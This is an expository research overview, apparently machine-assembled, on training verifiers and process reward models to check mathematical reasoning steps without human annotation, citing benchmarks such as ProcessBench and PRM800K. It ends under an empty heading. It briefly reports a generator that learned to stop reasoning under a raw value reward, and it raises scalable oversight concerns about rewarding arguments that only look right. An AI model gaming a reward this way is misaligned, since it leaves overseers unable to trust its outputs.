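# Training a Verifier to Check Reasoning Steps Without Human Annotation

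## What does it mean to check a reasoning step, and who usually supplies the labels?

Large language models usually work through a mathematical or scientific problem in written steps before stating an answer. A learned verifier is a model trained to judge this reasoning. It takes a problem and a written solution, and outputs a verdict on the whole solution or on each step. Developers use verifiers to choose the best of many candidate solutions and to provide reward when they train the model that writes the solutions. Both uses depend on accurate verdicts, and a verifier has to learn what a correct step looks like from examples. The best-known examples came from people, who read model-written solutions and marked each step. That work is slow and expensive, and it fails once the reasoning is too hard for the people marking it. Researchers have therefore looked for the same information in final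 answers, repeated sampling from a model, contests between models, and programs that check formal proofs.

### A wrong step and a right answer

Suppose the problem is to find the larger root of x² − 2x − 8 = 0, and a model writes:

1. To find the roots, factor the left-hand side.
2. x² − 2x − 8 = (x − 4)(x − 2).
3. So the roots are 4 and 2.
4. The larger root is 4.

Step 2 is false. The correct factorization is (x − 4)(x + 2), so the roots are 4 and −2. But the sign error affects only the smaller root, so the final answer is still right.

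The model that wrote these four lines is the generator, and any model that judges them is a verifier. An outcome reward model is a verifier that gives the whole solution one score. Developers usually train it to count a solution as correct if it ends in the reference answer, the known result that comes with the problem. The solution above meets that standard. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, and a reliable one would give step 2 a low score. Developers train it on step labels, which record whether each step is correct given the steps before it. A critic is a verifier that also explains the fault in words, here perhaps by pointing out that −4 times −2 is +8 when the product should be −8.

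Solutions like this are common. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions by twelve openly available models. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step. The share rose to 18.8% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, to 32.2% on one olympiad-level set, and to 51.8% on another, the hardest of the four.

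### Two meanings of "correct"

People who call a step correct may mean that it follows from what came before. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on learning verifiers, formalizes this with a verifier h that takes a problem x and the steps so far, τ₁ to τₗ. It returns YES if the last step τₗ is a valid inference from x and the earlier steps, assuming the earlier steps are correct, and NO otherwise. To check a whole solution, one runs h on the first step, then on the first two, and so on, and the first NO marks the first error. If an earlier step is wrong, h may return either answer. In the example, h returns YES at step 1 and NO at step 2, so it may return either answer at steps 3 and 4.

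They may also mean that the step leaves a good chance of reaching the right answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained their outcome reward model by labelling every step according to whether the solution's final answer matched the reference answer. The model's score partway through a solution therefore estimates the probability that the solution will reach the right answer. In this sense step 2 is good, since almost anyone who continues from it arrives at 4.

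A step can also be valid without bringing the solver closer to a correct answer. The step from the same equation to x = 2 + 8/x, for example, is valid but doesn't help a weak solver. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't account for progress. The chance of success depends on which generator continues from the step, since a strong one can recover where a weak one can't. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hard2Verify* that PRMs in general measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. This criticism fits PRMs whose labels come from sampling continuations of a step and counting how many reach a correct answer, but it is too broad for those trained on human labels.

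Human labels don't measure validity alone either. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to look for the first "major mistake", which they defined using both meanings, as a step that states something incorrect or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

### How people made the labels

In a small study at DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues had annotators compare model-generated solutions to grade-school word problems with a reference solution and mark the first major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and every step from it onwards as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Models trained only on final answers got nearly as many final answers right as models trained on human-written reasoning, but their reasoning was worse. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% of those from the best model trained by reinforcement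 learning directly on final answers contained at least one wrong step, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained by reinforcement learning on step-level feedback.

Two findings from that study matter for training without step labels. First, reward models trained only on final-answer labels agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels themselves, and using such a model as the reward cut the 12.4% to 5.5%. Final-answer labels can apparently provide some information about steps, though Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to their dataset. Second, the human judgments were noisy, even on grade-school arithmetic. The 12.4% is an average over raters. The figure was 2.1% if both raters had to agree that a step was wrong, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

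Most later work builds on the PRM800K dataset or is compared with it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected it at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using solutions to MATH problems written by a model fine-tuned from GPT-4. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step was correct and easy to verify, and it moved the solution forward. A neutral step was acceptable but made no progress. All other steps were negative. Before the main phase, each labeller had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time. The researchers also gave labellers unannounced test questions as they worked. After filtering, about 800,000 labels remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

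At first, labellers rated several alternative continuations at every step, and spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. For the remaining 95% or so of the data, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. The researchers preferred to show them solutions that the current PRM scored highly but whose final answer was wrong, because the PRM must have missed at least one error in each. From a smaller simulation, the researchers estimate that this selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The selection depended on reference answers, and the labellers saw those answers too, so even this standard example of human step labelling did not rely on human judgement alone.

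To test the resulting PRM, Lightman and colleagues had it pick one solution out of up to 1,860 for each of 500 held-out problems. It ranked solutions by the product of their step probabilities, so a single doubtful step lowered the whole score. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on quite different sets of solutions, so the comparison is less clean than it looks. More human labels for a fairer comparison were too expensive, so the researchers used the large PRM to label data for smaller models. The smaller PRMs were therefore trained on step labels that no person wrote. Training on step labels again gave better results than training on outcome labels, at every amount of data they tried.

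### Why the labels run out

Human labeling is limited by its cost, which rises with the difficulty of the problems. Pandit and colleagues hired annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, who spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps of olympiad-level solutions, or roughly 16 minutes a step. At that rate, a dataset the size of PRM800K would take about 215,000 hours, more than a hundred years of full-time work for one person. Their figure includes three rounds of review that a training set might skip, but even a fifth of the time would be more than 20 years of work.

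Labels can also become less useful when the generator changes. All the solutions in PRM800K came from one generator, and a new generator makes new kinds of error. This difference between the solutions a verifier learned from and those it must judge is called distribution shift, and Balcan and colleagues point out that it can become substantial when the generator adapts to the verifier's feedback. Lightman and colleagues found that their PRM kept its lead over the outcome reward model on recent school examinations in physics, chemistry and mathematics, with 72.9% of problems solved against 63.8%. But the same generator produced those solutions, so the test did not show how the PRM would do with a different one.

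The hardest limit on human labeling is the annotators' own competence. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find errors in existing solutions. The annotators still hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions, which don't exist for problems nobody has solved. Three annotators checked each solution, with up to two more added if they disagreed, and the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of the five agreed. Among the remaining flawed solutions, the first three annotators had been unanimous on 66.7% of the grade-school ones but only 47.8% of the hardest. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include the most difficult ones.

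This last limit is why the subject matters to people who work on AI safety. They use the term scalable oversight for ways that people can supervise AI systems whose work approaches or exceeds what people can do. If a system's reasoning is too long or too hard to check, training may reward arguments that only look right. Lightman and colleagues considered step-level supervision safer than supervising final answers because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while a final answer is only a proxy for that reasoning. Their argument is much weaker if people can no longer tell which steps to endorse. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add that evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find errors near the limit of expert ability.

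### Scoring a verifier

A verifier can fail by accepting a wrong step, which is a soundness error, or by rejecting a right one, which is a completeness error. A verifier that accepts only the steps it scores as almost certainly right will make few soundness errors but many completeness errors. Balcan and colleagues observe that when a verifier guides a generator, later steps build on any mistake the verifier accepts, whereas after a wrongful rejection the system can often just have the generator try again.

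*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) also distinguishes the case where the verifier correctly rejects a solution but marks the wrong step as the mistake. For single steps, this is still one of the same two verifier errors. If the verifier marks a step before the actual mistake, it has rejected a good step, and if it marks a later one, it has accepted a bad step.

ProcessBench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built, is the usual yardstick. It has 3,400 solutions, and for each the verifier must either name the first wrong step or declare that there is none. Later steps do not count, because their status is debatable: step 3 in the example above follows properly from step 2 and is still false. The score combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of fully correct solutions that the verifier passes, and b the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step.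 Then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

the harmonic mean of the two. A verifier that passes 90% of correct solutions and locates 50% of first errors gets 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4, or about 0.64 (papers usually print 64). A verifier that passes everything has a = 1 and b = 0, and its F1 is 0, where an ordinary average would have given it 0.5. This is a realistic failure. On the same task in Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an average accuracy of 49.4% and an F1 of 2.5, because it passed nearly every solution, good or bad.

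F1 alone is a poor measure of soundness because it weights a and b equally. A verifier with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 gets the same score as one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, although the second lets through far fewer errors and is probably better for rewarding a generator.

In the original tests of December 2024, five openly released PRMs scored between 26.6 and 42.1 on ProcessBench. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they only prompted to act as a critic, scored 87.9. Step-level data have remained useful since then. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the strongest PRM in its comparison had additional large-scale step supervision, while a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which are machine-made stand-ins for step labels, did very badly.

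*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses correct solutions from PRM800K, most of which GPT-4o altered to include errors such as circular reasoning and missing conditions. It contains 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. People scored 83.8 on it, and the best model tested scored 68.8. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones generators make by themselves.

Hard2Verify avoids this by using unaltered solutions from three leading models of 2025 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which require an open-ended solution such as a proof. It strictly counts a step as wrong if the step builds on an earlier mistake or relies on a result without proper justification, so steps 3 and 4 of the example would both fail, even though step 4 is true. One PRM that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The two benchmarks differ in their problems, generators and marking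 rules, so difficulty alone may not explain the drop.

IMO-GradingBench, from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), tests whether a model can verify proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper also found that, for most of the models it examined, a correct short answer did not guarantee correct reasoning.

### What "without human annotation" can mean

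Papers that claim to train a verifier without human annotation differ in what people still supply during training and in what determines whether a step is correct.

| Kind of supervision | What people still supply | What decides whether a step is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers, no step labels | Problems with known final answers | Inference from which solutions end in the right answer |
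| Human-labelled start | A first batch of step labels | A verifier trained on that batch, which labels new solutions |
| Formal checker | Problems and the rules of a formal language | A program that accepts or rejects formal steps |
| No labels of any kind | Problems only | Models' own judgments, compared or combined |

Most automatic labelling belongs in the first row. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that step labels had previously come from either costly annotators or reference answers, and describes dependence on either as the main obstacle to producing more. Reference answers are much cheaper than step labels, but they exist only for problems that somebody has already solved. They also suit questions that end in a number or a short expression better than proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

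When a verifier learns from a first batch of human labels and then labels more steps itself, it is unclear how well it will generalize beyond that batch and whether its mistakes will accumulate. A formal checker, such as the proof assistant Lean, doesn't have that problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a process reward model, which predicts whether a step is right, from a program, which checks it. However, a program can only check steps written in its own language, and most reasoning is in prose.

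The method of Rahman and colleagues belongs in the last row. It collects several verdicts from a model on the same solution and trains a PRM on the result, without reference answers or any other outside check on which verdict is true. People still contribute indirectly. They wrote the problems, and because PRM800K is public, a model that judges steps "without labels" may well have been trained on it or on similar text. Yang and colleagues, who rank such methods by decreasing human involvement, make a similar reservation. Their ranking shows who does the recurring work during learning, and a higher rank does not imply a more reliable system.

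Testing also still relies on human labels. Rahman and colleagues report their results on ProcessBench, whose labels come from experts, and they marked 788 steps by hand to check their machine-made labels. Training without human labels can use problems of any difficulty, but this kind of testing works only on problems where experts can still agree on the answer.

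## Can step labels be derived from final answers?

A reference answer shows only whether a solution's final answer is correct. A developer can use it to label a single step by having a model finish the solution many times from that step and counting how often it reaches the reference answer. Most automatic step labels come from a version of this count. Researchers have also extracted step scores from models trained on whole solutions. In 2026, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained a verifier to imitate a copy of itself that could see the reference solution.

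### Counting successful continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to value a position by playing on from it many times. For a solution with steps s₁ to s_K, the labelling goes as follows:

1. Cut the solution after step sᵢ, keeping the problem and everything up to that step.
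2. Have a model, called the completer, write N independent continuations. Each one ends in an answer aⱼ.
3. Compare every aⱼ with the reference answer a*.
4. Turn the comparisons into a label for sᵢ, and go on to the next step.

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label records only whether any of them did:

soft(sᵢ) = (number of aⱼ equal to a*) / N

hard(sᵢ) = 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a*, and 0 otherwise

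If three of eight continuations reach the reference answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Researchers call both kinds Monte Carlo labels.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to grade-school and MATH problems this way, with N = 8 and a 7-billion-parameter (7B) completer, and trained a PRM on the hard labels. The PRM then picked one of 256 solutions by LLaMA2-70B to each of 500 MATH problems. Its choice had the right answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. Using a PRM trained this way as the reward in reinforcement learning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while using an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

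The PRM also did better on MATH than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their dataset being four times as large, and to differences between PRM800K's solutions and those of the generators they tested. The result is therefore weak evidence about which labels are more accurate.

For a more direct check, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps of grade-school solutions by hand. With a 70B completer and N = 4, the hard labels agreed with theirs on 86% of the steps, and agreement fell when they increased N. Label quality also depended heavily on the completer. One that had not trained on the questions in the check did markedly worse, and they infer that a completer should learn the questions in advance. This suggests that the labels would be less reliable for problems well beyond the training set.

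The sampling also takes a lot of compute. Eight continuations per step for 440,000 solutions is about 35 million continuations if solutions average ten steps. OmegaPRM, a successor described in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), avoids most of this sampling by using binary search to find only the first wrong step. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution, then searches the later half if any reach the correct answer and the earlier half if none do. A 16-step solution then needs about four rounds of sampling instead of Math-Shepherd's 16. But the search can go to the wrong half if the completer recovers from an error or fails from a correct step.

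### Two ways to get the label wrong

Suppose a step contains an error that the completer corrects in a quarter of its continuations. Typically, 2 of 8 continuations then reach the reference answer, so the soft label is 0.25, but the hard label is 1, the same as for a correct step. The chance that at least one of eight continuations corrects the error is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90, compared with 0.68 for four continuations. Sampling more continuations therefore makes the hard label more likely to be wrong for a step like this one. This fits the drop in agreement above N = 4, which Wang and colleagues also attribute to false positives.

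A sound step on a hard problem can also be mislabeled. If the completer succeeds from it only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, and the step gets a hard label of 0. Getting that probability below 0.05 takes 59 continuations, but with that many, the wrong step above is practically certain to be labeled 1. Soft labels would still rate the wrong step higher, because with unlimited sampling they would settle at 0.25 for it and 0.05 for the sound step.

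A Monte Carlo label depends on the question and the completer, neither of which affects whether a step's algebra is valid, so the label can be wrong even with a perfect completer. Suppose a problem asks for the larger root of x² − 2x − 8, and a step incorrectly factors the polynomial as (x − 4)(x − 2). Nearly every continuation still reaches the correct answer, 4, so the step gets a label close to 1. If the problem had asked for the smaller root, the same step would have got a label close to 0.

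### How the labels compare with human ones

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team made the most careful comparison, in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained copies of the same 7B model, each on step labels from a different source, and tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions, where only the final answer counts.

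| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1, grade-school | ProcessBench F1, hardest set | ProcessBench F1, average | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Prompted 72B model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

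The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because their labels are for the same solutions. Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems, where the completer usually succeeds from a sound step, and much worse on hard ones. The human labels did best on average with the least data, but they were for different solutions.

On one of the olympiad-level sets, the PRM trained on the new Monte Carlo data did poorly on both parts of the F1 score. It passed only 41.3% of the correct solutions, while the judge-trained PRM passed 97.1%, and it located just 12.7% of the first errors. A PRM would learn to reject correct solutions if many of the sound steps in its training data for hard problems were labeled 0. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed 93.8% of the correct solutions in the same set but located only 7.4% of the errors, so label noise can make a verifier either too strict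 or too lenient.

The ranking nearly reverses when the PRMs are used to choose among eight solutions, and the PRM trained on human labels scores below both PRMs trained on the new data. The differences are small, and none of the four PRMs beats majority voting, which scores 66.2%. But the reversal makes sense, because a verifier does well on this test by predicting whether the final answer is correct, which is what Monte Carlo labels measure. Zhang and colleagues also looked at ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but still end in the right answer. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Several publicly released PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's own, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so they seem to be checking the answer more than the reasoning.

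To clean the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the error was. This consensus filtering kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on those samples did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds for the hard label, such as requiring at least two successful continuations out of eight. Every increase made the PRM worse, so a single success was the best criterion. Soft and hard labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better after it. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.6 on a sound step only blurs the distinction. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), a successor to Math-Shepherd, still trains on soft labels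 because they preserve how uncertain each estimate is. Soft labels are reasonable for predicting success, but the filtering result favours hard labels for judging validity.

The Qwen team's released PRMs, built with consensus filtering, scored 73.5 (7B) and 78.3 (72B) on ProcessBench, while the judge that filtered their data scored only 61.2 when prompted directly. The PRMs probably did better because the judge and the completer make different mistakes. The judge may accept a plausible false step that no continuation recovers from, and the completer may fail to reach the correct answer from a sound step that the judge can follow. Because some of the information in the labels came from what the judge already knew about mathematics, these PRMs are not evidence that final answers alone are enough.

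### Step scores from outcome training alone

*FreePRM* (2025) avoids sampling continuations because it takes a lot of computation and the automatic labels are noisy. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), the method bases its pseudo-labels on whether the final answer is correct. The survey groups it with implicit PRMs, which infer step rewards without step labels.

The best-known version comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It uses two copies of a language model, a fixed reference model π_ref and a trainable one π. The reward for a whole solution y is the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give it:

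r(y) = log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Training raises r(y) if the final answer is correct and lowers it if the answer is wrong. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum, with one term for each step:

r(sᵢ) = log [π(sᵢ | x, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(sᵢ | x, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)]

This term is the step's reward, and no step label went into it. To see what it measures, add up the rewards from s₁ to sᵢ. The total equals

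log E[e^r(y)],

where the average E runs over all the ways in which π_ref might continue from sᵢ. (The reference probabilities of the continuations cancel, and those under π sum to 1.) So the running total is again an estimate of how the continuations turn out, as in Math-Shepherd, but the model computes it without sampling any. Each step's reward is the change that the step makes to this estimate.

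On MATH, implicit PRMs beat the baselines and took fewer resources to develop. Training them on Math-Shepherd's step labels as well brought no further improvement, as one would expect if both methods extract much the same information from the final answers. But implicit PRMs have been weak at checking individual steps. Zhang and colleagues tested two 7B implicit PRMs, which scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench and accepted fewer than half of the correct solutions to grade-school problems.

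PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) uses the same formula while training a generator. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it updates the implicit PRM on each new batch of the generator's solutions, using only their outcome labels, and rewards the generator for both its steps and its final answers. Training the PRM on the generator's current output should limit distribution shift, but it also requires reference answers throughout.

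Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, check answers only in an earlier stage of training. In that stage, an ordinary reinforcement learning run, a value network learned to predict at every point in a solution whether the final answer would be right. They then froze the network and used its scores as the only reward for further training. With the raw scores, the generator learned to stop reasoning. It did as well as one trained with answer checks throughout only after they corrected the scores for length and reduced them to pass or fail.

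Their measurements also show that such a predictor may carry little information about early steps. After 256 tokens, it ranked solutions by eventual success very well, but largely because it distinguished hard problems from easy ones. Among attempts at the same problem, the probability that it scored a successful attempt above a failed one started near chance and reached 0.84 only after 4,096 tokens.

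### Is outcome data weaker in principle?

The poor ProcessBench scores could come from the training methods or from a real lack of information in final answers. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that for reinforcement learning, outcome data are not much weaker in principle. In their model a solution has H steps, and each step earns a reward that depends on the step and on the state in which the generator takes it. Process data record every reward, while outcome data record only the total. Jia and colleagues fit a function r̂ that assigns rewards to steps, choosing it so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. For any generator π, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then at most a constant times

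H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R| / δ) / n).

The error here is the difference between π's true expected total reward and the total that r̂ predicts. n is the number of recorded solutions, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often π takes that step in that state to how often the generator that produced the data does. Recording only totals therefore increases the error bound by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps, where earlier reasoning suggested that it might grow exponentially. Intuitively, the same step appears in many different solutions, so its contribution can be inferred by comparing their totals.

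The result rests on three assumptions, and written reasoning strains at least two of them:

- The true reward function must be among the candidates.
- The data must cover the states that π reaches. If the state includes everything written so far, as it normally does for a language model, two long solutions almost never share a late state. C is then as large as the corresponding ratio for whole solutions, which researchers usually consider prohibitively large. Process data would suffer from the same poor coverage, so outcome data are still not much worse, but the guarantee is weak for both.
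- The outcome must be the sum of the step rewards. A correct final answer is not a sum of valid steps, as the false factorization shows.

The theorem also bounds only the error in the expected total, so r̂ may still score individual steps incorrectly. It therefore supports using final answers to train a generator that reaches more right answers, but does not establish whether final answers can train a verifier to recognize a valid step.

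Jia and colleagues also prove a result that suggests a better use of continuations: an optimal process reward is the advantage of a step, which is the success rate after the step minus the rate before it. Rewarding the success rate itself, as Math-Shepherd's soft labels do, can lead to a worse generator. If the success rate was 5% before the sound step as well as after it, that step's advantage is 0. If the wrong step lowered the rate from 60% to 25%, its advantage is −0.35, so the sound step correctly ranks higher. Using the advantage still doesn't catch the false factorization, because the success rate is close to 1 both before and after it.

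### Training one model to solve and to verify

A developer can also skip step labels and use reference answers to train a model to judge whole solutions. In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single model to solve problems and to judge whether its own recent solutions were correct. The reference answer determines both rewards. Rewarding every correct verdict equally worked badly, because most solutions soon became correct and the model saw few wrong ones. They therefore scaled the reward by difficulty. If 6 of 8 attempts at a problem are right, accepting a right attempt earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. Accepting everything and rejecting everything then have the same expected reward, and the model can earn more only by distinguishing right attempts from wrong ones.

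The resulting 7B model judged its own solutions to 500 MATH problems with 87.2% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for the base model and 85.2% for GPT-4o. But the model solved 83.6% of these problems, so a verifier that accepted every solution would have scored only 3.6 points lower. A 1.5B model judged its solutions to the 2024 AIME, an American competition, with 56.7% accuracy. About 43% of those solutions were right, so rejecting all of them would have scored about the same.

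The graded scores behind the verdicts were more useful than the yes-or-no verdicts themselves, which don't identify what a generator should fix. When the 1.5B model weighted the votes of 16 solutions by its own confidence in them, it got 57.7% of the AIME problems right, compared with 52.0% for plain majority voting. Using a separate 8B PRM to choose a solution gave only 46.3%, which the researchers attribute to distribution shift.

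### A verifier that learns from a better-informed copy of itself

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train the verifier to explain the flaw, which makes it a critic in this report's terms. They observe that a model that cannot find an error on its own often can when it sees the reference solution, because it only has to compare the two solutions.

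The generator writes a solution y to problem x, and the verifier returns a verdict and written feedback. If the verifier rejects the solution, the generator revises it. This repeats until the verifier accepts a solution or the maximum number of rounds is reached.

To train the verifier, they give the same model two different prompts. The teacher V* sees the problem, the attempt and the reference solution y*. The student V_θ sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes its own verdict and feedback, and training moves its probabilities towards those that the teacher assigns:

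L_OPD(θ) = E[D(V_θ(· | x, y) ‖ V*(· | x, y, y*))]

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The method is called on-policy distillation, because the student learns from text that it wrote itself. A reinforcement learning term, L_RL, rewards the student if its verdict matches the actual correctness of the final answer. The full loss is

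L(θ) = L_OPD(θ) + λ · L_RL(θ),

where λ sets the weight of the verdicts. After training, the student works without reference solutions.

Wu and Raghunathan tested this with Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier, on competition problems that it got right in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts ("Hard") or never got right ("Hardest"). After up to 20 rounds of revision with the trained verifier, it solved 27.4% of Hard and 5.5% of Hardest. With the untrained verifier, it solved 20.6% of Hard. Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, solved 17.8% of Hard and 2.7% of Hardest without a verifier, but it had a single attempt and could not revise.

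The gains on science questions were much larger. On the hardest ones, accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. The unaided 32B model got 8.9%.

Several simpler recipes failed on the competition problems:

- Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly.
- Fine-tuning the student on feedback written by the teacher gave no gain. Wu and Raghunathan suspect that the student never learned to continue from its own wording, which drifts away from the teacher's.
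- Having a second model grade the feedback had little effect. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a meta-verifier for this, trained on human judgments of feedback, but Wu and Raghunathan had no access to it and substituted GPT-5.2. Their result is therefore weak evidence against meta-verification itself.

To test whether the feedback helps apart from the verdicts, they also replaced every verdict with the true one and varied only the text. Feedback from the untrained verifier added 5.2 percentage points on Hard compared with a bare statement that the solution seems to be wrong, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2.

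This is good evidence that the feedback is useful, but it doesn't show that the feedback is correct. All of these results are based on final answers, and Wu and Raghunathan report no test of whether the verifier locates the wrong step. Some of their examples are discouraging. In one, about a slow watch, the trained verifier rightly rejects the solution, but it calls an elapsed time of 140 hours incorrect and then calculates the correct time as 140 hours. A student that imitates a better-informed teacher may learn to sound certain about things only the teacher could know.

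### Training the generator with the verifier in the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then used the trained verifier to train a generator that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a generator when its final answer matches the reference answer. They kept the same reward but let the generator revise its solutions with feedback from the frozen verifier, a method they call verifier-in-the-loop training. The generator's first attempts, made without the verifier, improved from 36.7% to 47.7% on Hard and from 10.7% to 14.7% on Hardest. The same amount of additional RLVR brought no gain.

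In another experiment, they removed the reference solutions, so the generator had to learn from its own untrained feedback. The figures below cover both sets of problems together.

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, own untrained feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the improvement remains without reference solutions, which suggests that practice at revising matters more here than the quality of the verifier. Wu and Raghunathan list the middle row as not using oracle solutions. But training still rewarded the generator for matching the reference answer, so the experiment does not show that a system can improve without answers from people.

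### What people still supply

All these methods need problems that come with answers, usually a great many. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen built their training set from about 500,000 such problems. Li and colleagues used answers only for a small calibration sample in their final stage, but they had first trained the value network on about 560,000 solutions checked against answers. Yang and colleagues say this kind of training retains human influence in the target attached to each task.

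The generator or completer must also succeed some of the time. If every continuation fails, every step gets a Monte Carlo label of 0, so the verifier can't learn from the labels where the solution went wrong. An implicit PRM similarly has no successful attempts at that problem to compare with the failures. Self-trained verification can still work on a problem that the model has never solved, because the reference solution can reveal a flaw in an attempt. However, it requires someone to have written out that solution, not just the final answer.

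## Can a model's agreement with itself replace labels?

A developer without reference answers can sample several solutions to the same problem from a model and keep the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency. It significantly improved accuracy on arithmetic and commonsense questions across four language models, and five or ten samples were enough for most of the gain. The paper also suggested using the method to make better training data.

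Voting over answers works when correct solutions reach the same answer and wrong ones reach many different answers. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that voting can't help if the generator rarely or never writes a correct solution. The vote also reveals little about the reasoning. A solution containing the false factorization (x − 4)(x − 2) still ends in the winning answer, 4, so the vote would not expose the error. Labeling steps requires votes on the steps themselves. A verifier reads the same solution several times, judging every step each time, and the majority verdict on each step becomes its label.

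### What a majority can fix

Suppose a verifier judges a step 15 times, and each judgment is independently right with probability p. The majority is right if at least eight of the judgments are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(15, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 8 to 15.

For p = 0.7, the majority is right 95% of the time. In a ten-step solution where errors on different steps are independent, a single reading gets every step right with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, while the majority does so about 60% of the time. But voting raises accuracy only when p is above 0.5, and lowers it when p is below 0.5. For p = 0.45, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

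The assumption of independence is also too generous. All the votes come from the same model, so if it has learned a false rule, it will probably accept a step that uses that rule nearly every time it checks the step. If all the votes are wrong on the same 20% of steps, adding more votes can't raise accuracy above 80%. The votes on those steps are unanimous, so discarding steps with a split vote wouldn't remove the errors either.

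The model has some probability of judging any given step correctly. With enough votes, the majority is right on steps where that probability is above one half and wrong on steps where it is below. The share of steps above one half is therefore the limit that label accuracy approaches as votes are added, and only a better verifier or prompt can raise it. Harder problems are likely to have more steps below one half, where voting makes the labels worse.

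### Labels from sixteen verifications

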